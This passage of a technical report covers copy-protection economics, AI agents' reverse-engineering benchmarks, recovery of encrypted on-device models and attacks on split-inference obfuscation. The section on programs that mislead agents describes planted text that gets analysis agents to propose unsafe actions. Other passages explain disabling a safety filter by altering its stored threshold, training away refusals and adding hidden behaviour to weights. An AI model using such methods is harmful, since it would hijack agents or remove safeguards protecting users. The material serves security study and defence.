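An unprotected game would lose 20%, or $2 million. If Denuvo holds for six weeks, the loss falls to 5%, or $500,000. The delay saves $1.5 million, five times what Denuvo cost, even though the protection eventually failed. If it holds for twelve weeks, it saves almost the whole $2 million. If it fails on the first day, it saves nothing, and the publisher is out the $300,000 it paid for Denuvo.

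The publisher can't know in advance which of these will happen. Let R be the expected revenue, C the cost of protection and q the chance that it lasts twelve weeks instead of failing at once. Protection breaks even when

0.20 × R × q = C.

Here q = 300,000 / 2,000,000, or 15%, so the protection is worth buying even if the publisher expects it to fail five times out of six. A smaller game with an expected revenue of $1 million could save at most $200,000, so the same protection would never pay for itself. If part of the cost is a monthly fee, as some reports about Denuvo's contracts suggest, removing the protection after week twelve lowers C and makes it easier to break even.

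Between 2020 and 2025, q was probably far above 15% for a large game. The same-day bypasses of 2026 would bring it close to zero if they did as much damage as cracks. But if only a quarter of the people who would use a crack are willing to use a bypass, the first-day loss is 5% instead of 20%, and the protection still saves $1.5 million by making piracy unpleasant. That benefit lasts only until someone produces an ordinary crack. *Resident Evil Requiem*, which was bypassed within an hour, was on the list of voices38's cracks by September.

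### People and AI agents on the same programs

A shortage of skilled people protected most Denuvo games for years, and AI agents could end that shortage. An agent here is a language model that can run reverse-engineering tools and use the results to choose its next step. Several 2026 studies measured how well agents do this work, but none used a commercially protected game.

The most direct comparison with people is *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, October 2026), in which nine models were given two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. One program, RPC, used its own communication protocol with several layers of encoding and encryption. The other, Secrets, was an encrypted file manager with weaknesses in how it protected its key. Agents and people could read and search the code but not run it. For each program, graders checked seven points that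 an analyst should have understood.

| Analyst | RPC, out of 7 | Secrets, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The three best models matched the best people and took about 11 minutes per program, while the top ten people took 75 minutes for RPC and 47 for Secrets. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so an attacker can run it without a provider that might refuse the request.

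The way a model receives the code can also affect its score. Gemma 4 31B, which fits on a single graphics processor, scored 3.2 on RPC when it had to fetch functions one at a time. It scored a perfect 7.0 when Doria and colleagues gave it the whole program at once, translated into readable code by the free tool Ghidra. Its score on Secrets did not reliably improve.

Both programs were small, and the best agents tended to fetch large amounts of code and keep it all in context. To find the limits of this approach, Doria and colleagues measured the size of 4,000 real programs. Depending on the group, between 1.9% and 39.1% were too large for a model that can take in a million tokens, even in their more compact readable form. As machine instructions, the programs needed about twice the space.

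### Tests on puzzles and practice programs

Reverse engineers often practise on puzzles that hide a string called a flag. In September 2026, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues tested nine Claude and GPT models on 88 such puzzles in *Reveree*. Success rates ranged from 45% for a coding version of GPT-5.3 to 62% for Claude Opus 4.7, at a cost of $0.86 to $2.87 per puzzle solved.

The average combines easier and harder puzzles. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 93% of those from picoCTF, a competition for students, but only 48% of the harder ones from a New York University collection. Models may have solved some of the picoCTF puzzles from memory, since they could give some of the answers from the description alone. They could do this for very few of the harder puzzles, and when the researchers renamed or reworded puzzles they had solved, the models still solved most of them.

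The agents found 85% of their solutions within five minutes. With more money, more rounds or an instruction to persist, only 10% to 15% of failed agents went on to succeed. The failed agents could typically recover a program's structure but not work out what its central calculation did or which conditions a correct input had to meet. An attacker using one of these models could not count on solving a hard program by letting the agent run longer.

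The tasks in *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, May 2026) more closely resemble copy protection. They are crackmes, small practice programs that ask for a password, a file or a serial number and check it. Agents had five minutes and three attempts for each. Twelve of the programs were new, and eight were public ones that other people had written.

| Model | Six easier new programs | Six harder new programs | Eight public programs | Average cost per new program |
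|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | $0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 2 | 2 | $0.54 |
| Kimi K2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | $0.14 |

The new programs each had at most 54 lines of source code, so they are closer to exercises than to products. The lower scores on the public programs suggest that success on the new ones does not fully carry over. But the new programs use miniature versions of real protection methods, so the results can show which methods caused trouble.

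By December 2026, developers had released stronger models than any in these tests, so the success rates are better read as a minimum for what agents can now do. The rates are also hard to combine into a trend. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 48 studies up to July and found large differences in their tasks, data and scoring.

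### Which protections still stop agents

Simple versions of most methods no longer stop the best models. GPT-5.5 solved the crackmes that decrypted their checks at run time, looked for a debugger, contained misleading branches or used a tiny custom interpreter. But in May, Claude Opus 4.7, a slightly weaker model, ran out of time on the ones with misleading branches and debugger checks.

GPT-5.5 failed to solve only one of the new programs, and that program had no deliberate obfuscation. It was a 28-line serial-number check written in Rust, whose standard libraries added hundreds of kilobytes of unrelated code. GPT-5.5 solved a similar program in Go that was three times as large, so size alone does not explain the failure. Each model had only one five-minute run at each program, so chance may have played a part.

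Code obfuscated in several ways is harder for a model to restore than code obfuscated in only one. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code? (2026)*, a study from April, applied six kinds of obfuscation in all 63 possible combinations and asked models to restore the original code. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, were already old. With all six kinds combined, DeepSeek-R1 scored 63% for preserving the code's original meaning, and a smaller model trained specifically for the task scored 58%.

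Those percentages measure how similar the result is to the original, so they do not mean that 63% of attacks would succeed. The model can also damage the code. When the obfuscation only replaced instructions with longer equivalents, the obfuscated code scored 86%, and DeepSeek-R1's restored version scored 82%. When the obfuscation added misleading branches, the same model cut the estimated effort of reading the code by nearly two-thirds but again lost a little of the meaning. An attacker who only wants to know roughly what a function does might accept that loss, but one who needs a working copy could not.

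Full-scale custom interpreters are probably still a serious obstacle. None of the agents in these tests had to recover a whole program protected by a commercial interpreter. In the VMProtect measurements described earlier, one run of a protected cryptographic function took about three million instructions. At five tokens per instruction, the trace would fill a million-token context window 15 times.

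Instead of reading the trace itself, an agent can write a program to simplify it, as researchers have done since at least 2015. Specialised models can also help with parts of the job. *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation (2026)* describes one that labels the parts of a custom interpreter with 99.8% accuracy. An analyst can use those labels to find the handlers, but still has to work out what the protected program does.

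*Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) also lists time limits as an obstacle for agents. An agent can take many seconds to decide on a step, so a program could stop if too much time passes between two of its actions. Such a limit works best against both agents and people when a remote server enforces it, because an attacker can pause a local clock.

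### Programs that mislead agents

A vendor can also plant text in a program to mislead an AI agent. Language models process a program's text as well as its instructions, and they sometimes mistake text they are analysing for orders to follow. An agent might therefore follow a planted note that says to skip a section or run a certain command, though a person would find the note odd.

*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, July 2026) tested two models on 20 programs containing planted text that called for an unsafe action. The models proposed that action in 35 of 40 cases, but never did so with clean versions of the same programs. Clearly labelling the program's text as data when presenting it to the models reduced the 35 cases to 15.

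A check outside the model then stopped all 15 by comparing each proposed action with what the human analyst had authorised, and it still allowed all 40 legitimate requests. A defence of this kind can therefore work very well against a careless attacker but fail completely against one who has set up the agent properly.

Planted text can also lead an agent to false conclusions. If the same misleading string appears in the output of three analysis tools, the agent may count it as three pieces of evidence. Santos-Grueiro found that a simple rule requiring several supporting records accepted 23 of 40 false claims. Grouping records by the place in the program they came from reduced this to zero without rejecting any true claims.

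Malware writers have begun planting such text in real programs. A software vendor would have to be more cautious, because customers' antivirus products may also use AI agents, and a legitimate program that tried to manipulate them would look like malware.

### One break for everyone

Even a protection that costs a great deal to break may be cheap to break per user. Suppose a crack takes 500 hours of expert work worth $100 an hour, or $50,000 in total. If 200,000 people download the result, it has cost 25 cents for each of them. Let F be the cost of the first break, m the extra cost for each further user and n the number of users. The average cost is

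F / n + m.

For an ordinary crack, m is almost zero because users only have to download a file. Increasing F delays the first break but hardly affects the average once n is large. This is why two crackers were enough to supply everyone who wanted a pirated copy of the games they broke, and why it matters little that most customers lack the skill to attack a program themselves.

Vendors can try to increase m by making every copy different, such as by giving each its own bytecode encoding. This does not help if the first attacker can share the cracked copy, since everyone else can use it. Tying each copy to its owner's hardware prevents simple sharing, but a crack removes that restriction, and the hypervisor bypass makes every computer answer the hardware checks as one licence requires.

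Making each copy of a program different works if each copy has to authenticate to something the attacker doesn't control. Suppose every copy of an online service's program has its own key. An attacker who extracts and publishes one key has broken only one account, and the server can block that key as soon as it appears on a hundred machines. The attacker then has to break another copy for each additional user. Variation also hinders an attacker who wants to alter copies on other people's computers, because a patch made for one copy may not work on another.

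Variation between copies can also identify who leaked one. In 2024 Irdeto introduced an invisible watermark for games, aimed particularly at leaks before release, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Denuvo*. Only a limited number of testers and reviewers have a copy at that stage, and they could lose jobs or contracts for leaking it. The watermark is much less of a threat to someone who bought the game under a false name.

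AI agents could make variation less useful by lowering m. If breaking each copy takes an expert ten hours at $100 an hour, breaking a thousand copies costs $1 million. If an agent can repeat the break for $2 a copy, the total is $2,000. The crackmes that ask for serial numbers are a small example of a break that works for every customer. To pass, the agent had to write a program that produced valid serial numbers for user names it had never seen. GPT-5.5 did this for two of the three new crackmes of that type.

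Updates limit how long a successful attack stays useful if customers need the current version. A cracked copy of a single-player game keeps working after an update comes out. An online game can refuse connections from old versions, which forces attackers to redo their work after each update, at least on the parts that changed.

The benefit depends on how long attackers take to break each update compared with the time between updates. If an update appears every 28 days and attackers need 21 days to break it, they have a working version for seven days in 28, or a quarter of the time. If agents cut the work to two days, that rises to 26 days in 28, or 93%. The vendor could respond by updating every few days, but would have to test each new version before sending it to customers.

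## How encrypted AI models are recovered from user devices

Frequent updates protect an AI model on a customer's phone much less than they protect an online game. A copied model needs no server, so it can still recognise faces or summarise text long after the vendor has released a better one. Developers therefore have more reason to keep the model secret from the start, and many encrypt it. But a model consists mostly of numbers, which attackers can usually reuse more easily than machine code.

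### What an app ships and how it loads

An app that runs a model on the device contains the weights, a description of the model's architecture, and a runtime library. The architecture is a list of calculations, such as multiplying the input by one block of weights and then setting negative results to zero. The runtime library is ordinary machine code that reads this list and carries out the calculations.

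A model's weights and architecture usually come in one file. *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the main formats, including .tflite for Google's LiteRT, .mlmodel for Apple's Core ML and .pte for ExecuTorch. The file also specifies the form of the inputs and outputs, and may include the labels or vocabulary that turn the model's numerical output into words.

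Developers often shrink the weights with quantization, which stores each one as a small whole number, along with a scale that many weights share. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.52 becomes 52 and fits in one byte instead of four. A model with 3 billion weights then takes 3 GB instead of 12.

Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *DeMistify*, describe how apps load such files. An encrypted model goes through roughly these steps:

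1. The app finds the model file or downloads it. Some apps also check a licence.
2. The app obtains the key and decrypts the file, either before loading it into memory or afterwards.
3. The runtime library reads the architecture, sets memory aside for intermediate results, and assigns the calculations to the main processor, the graphics processor or a dedicated AI chip.
4. For every input, the chosen processor reads the weights and calculates with them.

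After decryption, the plain weights are in memory. The processor multiplies by them rather than running them as instructions, but it still needs their true values. For example, a weight of 0.52 stored as 52 is 34 in hexadecimal, and the toy packer's key of 5A would turn it into 6E, or 110. A processor that used the encrypted byte would multiply by 1.10 instead of 0.52, and with every weight wrong in this way, the model's answers would be meaningless. Homomorphic encryption lets a processor compute with encrypted weights, but it is still far too slow for a phone.

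An app that decrypts its model in memory may have to keep the decrypted weights there for as long as it uses the model. A developer describes such an app in a 2026 question on Apple's developer forum, *MLModelAsset(specification:blobMapping:) with mlprogram model*. The app crashed or produced invalid numbers if it released the decrypted data sooner. Its predictions were also much slower than with Apple's usual loading method, which would have required writing the decrypted weights to disk.

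A developer could instead decrypt one part of the model at a time, as some packers do with code. But a typical language model uses nearly all its weights for every word it produces, so the device would have to decrypt them again each time. If a phone can decrypt 6 GB a second, this would add half a second per word for a model with 3 GB of weights.

Decrypting a model one piece at a time protects it less than the same method protects code, because most models use every layer to process each input. An attacker who records a single run can therefore collect almost all the weights. Some large models are divided into "experts" and use only a few of them for each word, so an attacker would need more varied inputs to expose them all.

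### Copying without understanding

Changing a single bit can break machine code. For example, the toy function B8 2A 00 00 00 C3 returns 42. If one bit changes and B8 becomes B9, the function puts 42 in a different register and returns whatever the usual register already contained.

Weights tolerate small errors much better than machine code does. If an attacker recovers a weight as 0.53 instead of 0.52, an input of 10 contributes 5.3 to the next stage instead of 5.2, and that is one term among hundreds or thousands. Quantization, which rounds every weight, depends on this tolerance. An approximate copy of a model can therefore be nearly as valuable as the original.

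The tolerance has limits, because some weights matter far more than others. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe a method called NNSplitter, which keeps the correct values of 0.002% of the weights in protected hardware. Without those values, the model's accuracy fell to 10%.

An attacker also doesn't have to understand the weights to use them, and even the developer can't explain what most of them do individually. Someone with the complete file can often run the model with the same runtime library, which is usually free. A competitor who copies the weights gets the result of the training without paying for the data, the computing time or the failed attempts. The third premise, that what the owner observes is enough to read, copy or alter the program, therefore holds more firmly for weights than for code.

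### Two large studies of Android apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large study of how apps protect their models. The researchers searched 46,753 Android apps for machine-learning libraries and model files, then measured the entropy of each file. Encrypted files scored close to the maximum of 8, while ordinary model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5.

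| App store | Apps examined | Apps with models on the device | Share of these with encrypted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 26% |
| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 59% |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 66% |
| Total | 46,753 | 1,468 | 59% |

The other 602 apps, or 41%, had no encryption, so anyone could copy their models by unpacking the app file. The true number of apps with models was probably somewhat higher, because in a test on 219 apps known to use machine learning, the search missed 30 that used less common libraries.

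Sun and colleagues then ran apps with encrypted models on their own device and used instrumentation to watch the memory. By default they copied each large block just before the app released it, because by then the model was complete and decrypted. They could easily recognise many models from layer names such as "conv1" and "relu". When the format was unfamiliar, they looked for a block the same size as the encrypted file.

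Researchers recovered 18 distinct models used by 347 apps, about two-fifths of the apps with encryption. Some vendors had encrypted their files several times or had also encrypted the surrounding code, but the decrypted model still appeared in memory.

A few models affected many apps because developers often buy models from specialists such as SenseTime. One model for liveness detection, which checks that a real person and not a photograph is in front of the camera, was in 81 apps. An attacker needs to recover a shared model only once to break its protection in every app that uses it, including apps whose developers took more care with the rest of their code.

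Ren and colleagues built DeMistify, a tool that lets an attacker use an app's model without extracting the weights. It finds the functions the app uses to load and run the model, works out the order in which the app calls them, and calls them itself with inputs the attacker chooses. The app's own code decrypts the model, reads the file format and does the calculations. Any licence check usually runs as part of the same functions and succeeds, because the attacker is using a genuine copy of the app.

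DeMistify obtained meaningful results from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps on Google Play (83%). Of these apps, 821 stored their models in custom formats, and the tool could still use the models in 88% of them. A custom format makes a copied file hard to read, but the app contains the code to read it.

The attack resembles code lifting against a white-box cipher. The attacker gets a working model to query without limit, but not a file of weights to retrain or convert for another system. Ren and colleagues tested only Android apps from September 2021 and excluded those protected well enough to defeat common unpacking tools, so the success rate may not apply to the best-protected apps now.

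### Where recovery still fails

Later researchers found recovery from memory less reliable than the early results suggest. In a pilot study for their watermarking tool, reported in *THEMIS* (2025), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried Sun and colleagues' method on several apps with encrypted models. It failed on nearly half the models. Some of the recovered models lacked information about their inputs and outputs, so they didn't work under normal conditions. In other cases, the app used an unfamiliar decryption function, and the copied memory contained no valid model.

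Huang, Zhang and colleagues recorded the app's function calls while it used the model and recovered the missing information from the data passed between them. The unfamiliar decryption functions remained a problem.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues likewise caution that custom encryption and custom runtime libraries can make a model hard to identify, decrypt and extract. A vendor can also compile the model into machine code, leaving no separate model file. Even then, the REDLC attack has reconstructed models from compiled programs in a form that an attacker can retrain.

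These obstacles mainly affect the fourth premise, that the work is practical for the attacker. They can stop a tool that processes thousands of apps automatically, but a person who wants a particular model can spend weeks studying its app. AI agents may reduce that time, since they can already analyse small unfamiliar programs about as well as expert reverse engineers.

### Apple's encryption for Core ML

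Apple offers developers a ready-made system for encrypting models. Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020), the transcript of a conference session, explains how it works:

1. The developer requests a key in Xcode, Apple's programming tool. Apple's server creates the key, stores it and sends the developer a copy.
2. Xcode encrypts the model when it builds the app. For a model that users will download separately, it encrypts the download.
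3. When the app loads the model for the first time, the phone's operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it securely. Later loads don't need a connection.
4. Core ML decrypts the model in memory. The copy in the phone's storage stays encrypted.

Using an encrypted model takes the developer little extra work. Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* says the app loads it the same way as any other built-in model.

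Apple's model encryption is much better than leaving the file unencrypted, because someone who unpacks the app no longer gets a usable model. It also hides the key better than an app that ships with its own key. FairPlay, Apple's heavily obfuscated system for digital rights management, handles both the key and the decryption. In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, Pastuszak (2026) found that the system uses AES-128 but couldn't recover the key.

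Pastuszak could still use an encrypted model by attaching a debugger to the running app and having the model make predictions from his own inputs. As with DeMistify, the attacker didn't need the key because the app had legitimate access to the model. An iPhone's owner normally can't replace the operating system, so the second premise, that the owner can observe everything, is weaker there than on a PC. But Pastuszak's result shows that limited access to one running app can be enough to use its model.

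According to Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model*, the company's service for its phones loads an encrypted model only if the requesting app's name, version and developer key match a policy file. This stops an unrelated app from loading the model, but someone who controls a permitted app could presumably still send requests through it.

In 2026 Apple introduced Core AI, a newer framework for neural networks. Its developer overview, *Core AI*, doesn't mention encryption. In the conference session *Meet Core AI* (2026), an Apple engineer explains that each device adapts a model to its own chips before first use and keeps the adapted copy for later. A developer who encrypts the original file therefore also has to consider that copy.

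### Secret weights, secret rules and enforced limits

A developer may encrypt the files on a device to keep the model's weights secret, to hide the rules of a content filter, or to stop people from using the model in ways the developer forbids.

Filter rules are especially hard to keep secret because they can be as short as a list of phrases, which anyone can read. Once one person publishes the list, encrypting the other copies no longer keeps it secret. In 2025, BlueFalconHD published decrypted safety files for Apple's on-device models in *Decrypted Generative Model Safety Files for Apple Intelligence*. Someone who knows a filter's rules can look for wording the filter misses, but the filter still works on every phone where nobody has changed it.

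Enforcing a limit requires integrity, as with the PIN check in the one-time password app, because an attacker who can change the limit doesn't need to read it. Suppose an app's filter gives each answer a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks any answer above 50. The limit is 32 in hexadecimal, which the toy cipher stores as 68. If an attacker changes the stored byte to E8, the app decrypts it to B2, or 178. No score can be that high, so the attacker has disabled the filter without learning the key or reading any of the filter's rules.

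A cipher mode such as AES-GCM can catch this change. It adds a check value that only someone with the key can calculate, so the app can refuse to load an altered file. The attacker can still change the threshold in memory after the app has decrypted the genuine file. If the filter is separate from the model, the attacker can also call the model without running the filter.

Developers build some limits into a model's weights by training it to refuse certain requests, and an attacker who recovers the weights can train the refusals away. Some changes may not require retraining. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe an attack, TYPHON, that directly calculates new values for selected weights and can add hidden behaviour while leaving ordinary answers intact.

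Protecting a model's integrity also protects users from outsiders. An attacker could add a hidden trigger to a traffic-sign recogniser, rebuild the app and persuade drivers to install it. The usual checks by app stores and operating systems can help here because the phone's owner is the victim, but they help much less when the owner makes the changes.

Research on defences has focused more on keeping models secret than on protecting them from inputs designed to fool them. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers published between 2019 and 2025. Half of the proposed defences dealt with theft of intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attacks. Roughly a third of the attack papers concerned inputs designed to fool a model, but none of the defence papers addressed them.

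### Obfuscated models

Model obfuscation changes how a model looks without changing its answers. The survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues gives results for three such tools, and for MMGuard, which ties a model to one app:

| Tool | Method | Reported effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Renames parts of the model and adds misleading connections and layers | Structural similarity to the original falls to 0.67 | About 20% more memory; app grows by 3.2 to 59.8 MB |
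| DynaMO | Transforms weights so that pairs of operations give the right result only together | Weight extraction falls from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory |
| CustomDLCoder | Replaces the model file with generated C or C++ code | No standard model file to find | Developer has to build and ship that code |
| MMGuard | Makes correct answers depend on a key derived from the app's signature | A copied model is useless without the key | Adds 449 milliseconds to start-up on average |

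DynaMO's developers designed it after finding that an attacker could get past ModelObfuscator by watching the app run. DynaMO changes a model's weights in ways that cancel out. As a simplified example, suppose a model multiplies its input by 3 and then by 4. Doubling the first weight and halving the second puts 6 and 2 in the file instead. An input of 5 still gives 60, since 5 × 6 × 2 equals 5 × 3 × 4, but neither original weight is in the file.

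This could hinder an attacker who wants the exact weights, perhaps to compare them with those of a public model. But someone who wants a working copy can use the 6 and the 2 together without learning that the originals were 3 and 4. Sun and colleagues didn't count obfuscated models as protected because, they wrote, obfuscation may make a model harder to understand but doesn't prevent an attacker from reusing it.

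MMGuard gives stronger protection against simple copying because the model's file doesn't work by itself. It also stops the app from running an altered model. MMGuard automatically protected 37 of the 43 apps tested. But the app has to calculate the key and run the checks on the user's phone, so an attacker can observe these steps or change the code that performs them.

### Watermarks

Watermarking a model helps its owner prove later that another model is a copy. The owner changes the weights slightly so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer whenever an input contains a secret mark, such as a small square in the corner of a photograph. If a competitor's model gives the same wrong answer to marked inputs, it is probably a copy.

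THEMIS automates watermarking for app stores, since many app developers don't know how to watermark a model. It extracts the model from a finished app much as a thief would, converts it to an editable form, calculates the changed weights without retraining, and rebuilds the app.

The tool watermarked the models in 327 of 403 real apps, or 81%. Most watermarked models gave the chosen answer to more than 80% of the marked inputs. The watermark can reduce a model's normal accuracy. The reduction was as much as 12.76% when the tool had no list of the model's labels. Some of the failures came from unknown decryption functions and from measures that stop people rebuilding the app, which suggests that these can also delay someone trying to steal a model.

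An 80% success rate can still be convincing evidence. Suppose the owner tries 20 marked pictures on a suspicious model that chooses between ten labels, and 16 produce the chosen wrong answer. If an unrelated model picked labels at random, the chance of at least 16 matches would be

Σ C(20, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9²⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from 16 to 20,

or about one in three trillion. Real models don't guess at random, so the owner should also test the same pictures on unrelated models.

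A thief who suspects a watermark can try to damage it. Converting the model to another format may disturb the altered answers that form the watermark, and the thief's app can adjust each picture before passing it to the model or hide the model's confidence scores. Even an intact watermark helps only if the owner finds the copy and can act against whoever is using it.

### Keeping the model on a server

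As with ordinary code, a vendor can avoid most of these attacks by keeping the model on its own server. The server also runs the content filter, so a customer can't skip it or change its threshold.

Many apps already used remote models in 2020. Sun and colleagues found 1,341 apps that used remote models from three large providers, 1,468 that had models on the device, and 182 that used both. The remote models mostly handled speech and text. Face recognition and liveness detection ran on the phone, where the app could process live pictures quickly and without a connection. Running a model locally also keeps the user's data on the phone and saves the vendor the cost of a server. In *Meet Core AI*, Apple advertises that even a model with 70 billion weights can run on its devices with no cost per token.

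A server hides the weights but has to reveal the answers, and an attacker can use these to train an imitation, called a surrogate model. The attacker sends many inputs to the vendor's model f and records its answers. Training then adjusts the surrogate g to make the average difference between the two as small as possible:

(1/N) × Σ d(f(xᵢ), g(xᵢ)),

where N is the number of recorded inputs and d measures how far apart two answers are.

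The surrogate's weights can be completely different from the original's, as long as it gives similar answers to the inputs customers care about. Imitating one narrow skill, such as sorting photographs of plants, takes far fewer examples than imitating a general-purpose language model. The surrogate may fail on unusual inputs that the attacker never tried.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers collected questions and answers from models in Android apps and used them to train surrogate models. Inputs designed to fool the surrogates also fooled the original models, so the surrogates were accurate enough to help an attacker defeat the originals.

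A vendor with a server can make imitation harder by revealing less in each answer. A reply of "cat" gives the surrogate less to learn from than "70% cat, 25% fox, 5% dog". The vendor can also charge for every query, limit how many each account can send, and look for accounts that seem to be collecting training data.

A server can limit how often an attacker queries a model, but a model on the device has no such limit if the attacker can call it freely. Suppose an attacker needs 100,000 answers to train a surrogate model. If a server allows each account 1,000 queries a day, collecting them through one account would take 100 days. A phone that answers in 20 milliseconds could produce them in about 33 minutes, without the attacker ever decrypting the weights.

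## Running a model partly or wholly inside protected hardware

Attackers can copy a model out of an app's memory because the decrypted weights have to sit somewhere the device's owner can read. A trusted execution environment (TEE) would put the weights out of the owner's reach, and many phones and laptops already have one. But manufacturers built these protected areas for small jobs such as storing payment keys, not for anything as large as running a language model.

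Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, measured the difficulty of running a language model inside Arm TrustZone, a TEE that many mobile devices have, using a development board with a mobile processor. The model Llama-3-8B takes about 8 GB at one byte per weight, and phones have at most 24 GB of memory in total. Reserving 8 GB permanently would leave too little for other apps, but claiming it only when needed delayed the first word of the answer by 11.6 seconds. TrustZone software also can't normally use the device's AI chip, and reading a 512-token prompt on the main processor alone took 164 seconds.

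*LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports an average slowdown of 112 times when a model runs entirely inside a TEE without an accelerator. Researchers have therefore tried to do most of the computation on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) without letting its owner read the model's weights.

### Splitting the work with an ordinary GPU

Each layer of a language model multiplies a table of input numbers, X, by a block of weights, W, and then applies some simple functions to the result. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that multiplying by weights accounts for about 66% of the computation, multiplying intermediate results by each other for another 25%, and everything else for less than 8%. In split inference, the GPU does the multiplications and the protected area does the rest.

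The owner can read the GPU's memory, so the protected area disguises the weights before it releases them. Let O(W) be the disguised weights. The GPU computes X O(W), and the protected area applies a recovery step R, which must satisfy

R(X O(W)) = XW.

R must also take far less work than computing XW. Otherwise, the protected area might as well do the multiplication itself.

The second condition rules out the most obvious disguise, adding a random number to every weight. If O(W) = W + N, the protected area has to subtract XN afterwards, and computing XN takes as long as computing XW. For one row of input and a W with 768 rows and 768 columns, each product takes 589,824 multiplications.

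Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that seven published schemes use only four cheaper disguises, alone or together. The last column gives the work for one row of input at the same size:

| Disguise | What the GPU receives | How the protected area recovers XW | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask S, which is nearly all zeros | W + S | Subtracts XS | About 5,900 if 1% of S is not zero |
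| Low-rank mask L, the product of a tall, thin matrix A and a short, wide matrix B | W + L | Subtracts (XA)B | About 3,100 if A has two columns |
| Column permutation P | WP | Puts the columns back in order | No arithmetic |
| Column scaling D | WD | Divides each column by its own factor | 768 |

A low-rank mask can change every weight, but all its columns are combinations of the same few columns. The number of those shared columns is the mask's rank.

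A vendor can combine these disguises in any order and repeat them. Zhou and colleagues proved that every affordable combination is equivalent to

O(W) = (W + S + L)DP.

Two permutations in a row amount to one permutation, and two scalings to one scaling. Scaling or reordering a mask also keeps it sparse if it was sparse and low-rank if it was low-rank. Repeating these disguises therefore gives a vendor no new protection, and an attack on the combined form works against all of them.

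### Matching columns to a public model

Suppose W has the columns (3, 4) and (2, −1). The protected area multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps them, so the GPU receives (10, −5) and (6, 8). For the input (1, 1), the GPU returns (5, 14). The protected area swaps these two numbers and divides them by 2 and 5, which gives the correct answer, (7, 1).

The GPU's owner has never seen (3, 4), but (6, 8), drawn as an arrow, points in the same direction because scaling changes only an arrow's length. Swapping the columns only reorders them.

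This matters because few vendors train a language model from nothing. Most take a public model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, and fine-tuning barely changes the columns' directions. Suppose the public model has the columns (3, 5) and (3, −1). Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows agree, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle:

| | Disguised column (10, −5) | Disguised column (6, 8) |
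|---|---|---|
| Public column (3, 5) | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| Public column (3, −1) | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The attacker can now undo the swap. Shrinking (6, 8) to the length of its public match gives about (3.5, 4.7), which has the right direction but is a sixth too long. The attacker can correct the lengths with some training on answers from the real model.

Wang, Dong and colleagues call this attack ArrowMatch. They tried it on models from the BERT, GPT-2 and ViT families protected by five published schemes, and more than 98% of their matches were correct. The resulting copies performed 1.67 times as well as copies made without the weights. An attacker with the undisguised weights would have made copies that performed 1.70 times as well.

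The same researchers then proposed a defence, ArrowCloak. It scales and reorders the columns as before, but also adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each, which changes the columns' directions. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did little better than an attacker who had no weights. The researchers argued that breaking ArrowCloak is as hard as solving the noisy equations in the learning with errors (LWE) problem.

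*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the argument fails. A scheme is as hard to break as LWE if anyone who could break it could also solve LWE. ArrowCloak's developers did not show this, but only rewrote their own equation to look like an LWE problem. The equation's numbers also lack the independent, random distribution that LWE requires.

A flawed proof alone doesn't make a scheme breakable, but Liu and colleagues also broke ArrowCloak itself. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, works because ArrowCloak adds a multiple of the same vector to every column. If that vector were (0, 0, 1), the mask would change only the third number in each column, and an attacker could compare the other two as before. A real mask points in an arbitrary direction, but ArrowCloak adds it to hundreds of columns in different amounts, so it is usually the direction in which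 the released columns vary most, and a standard calculation finds it.

ArrowRevelio needs only the public model and one copy of the disguised weights, with no queries and no training data. It matched at least 99.92% of the columns in each of six tests. The rebuilt classification models gave the same answers as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs.

Using more secret vectors makes the attack less useful but requires more computation in the protected area. With 64 of them in a BERT model, the rebuilt copy matched the original on 95.5% of inputs. With 512, it matched on 48%, which is no better than guessing in a task with two possible answers. Removing a mask of rank 512 takes 2 × 512 × 768 = 786,432 multiplications per row in a layer of 768 by 768. Computing XW directly takes 589,824, so at that rank the protected area would do fewer multiplications by computing XW itself than by using the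 GPU.

### Collapse

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues presented Collapse, which attacks the whole family (W + S + L)DP. The attacker owns the device, runs the model normally and records everything the GPU handles, but can't see inside the TEE. The attack also assumes that:

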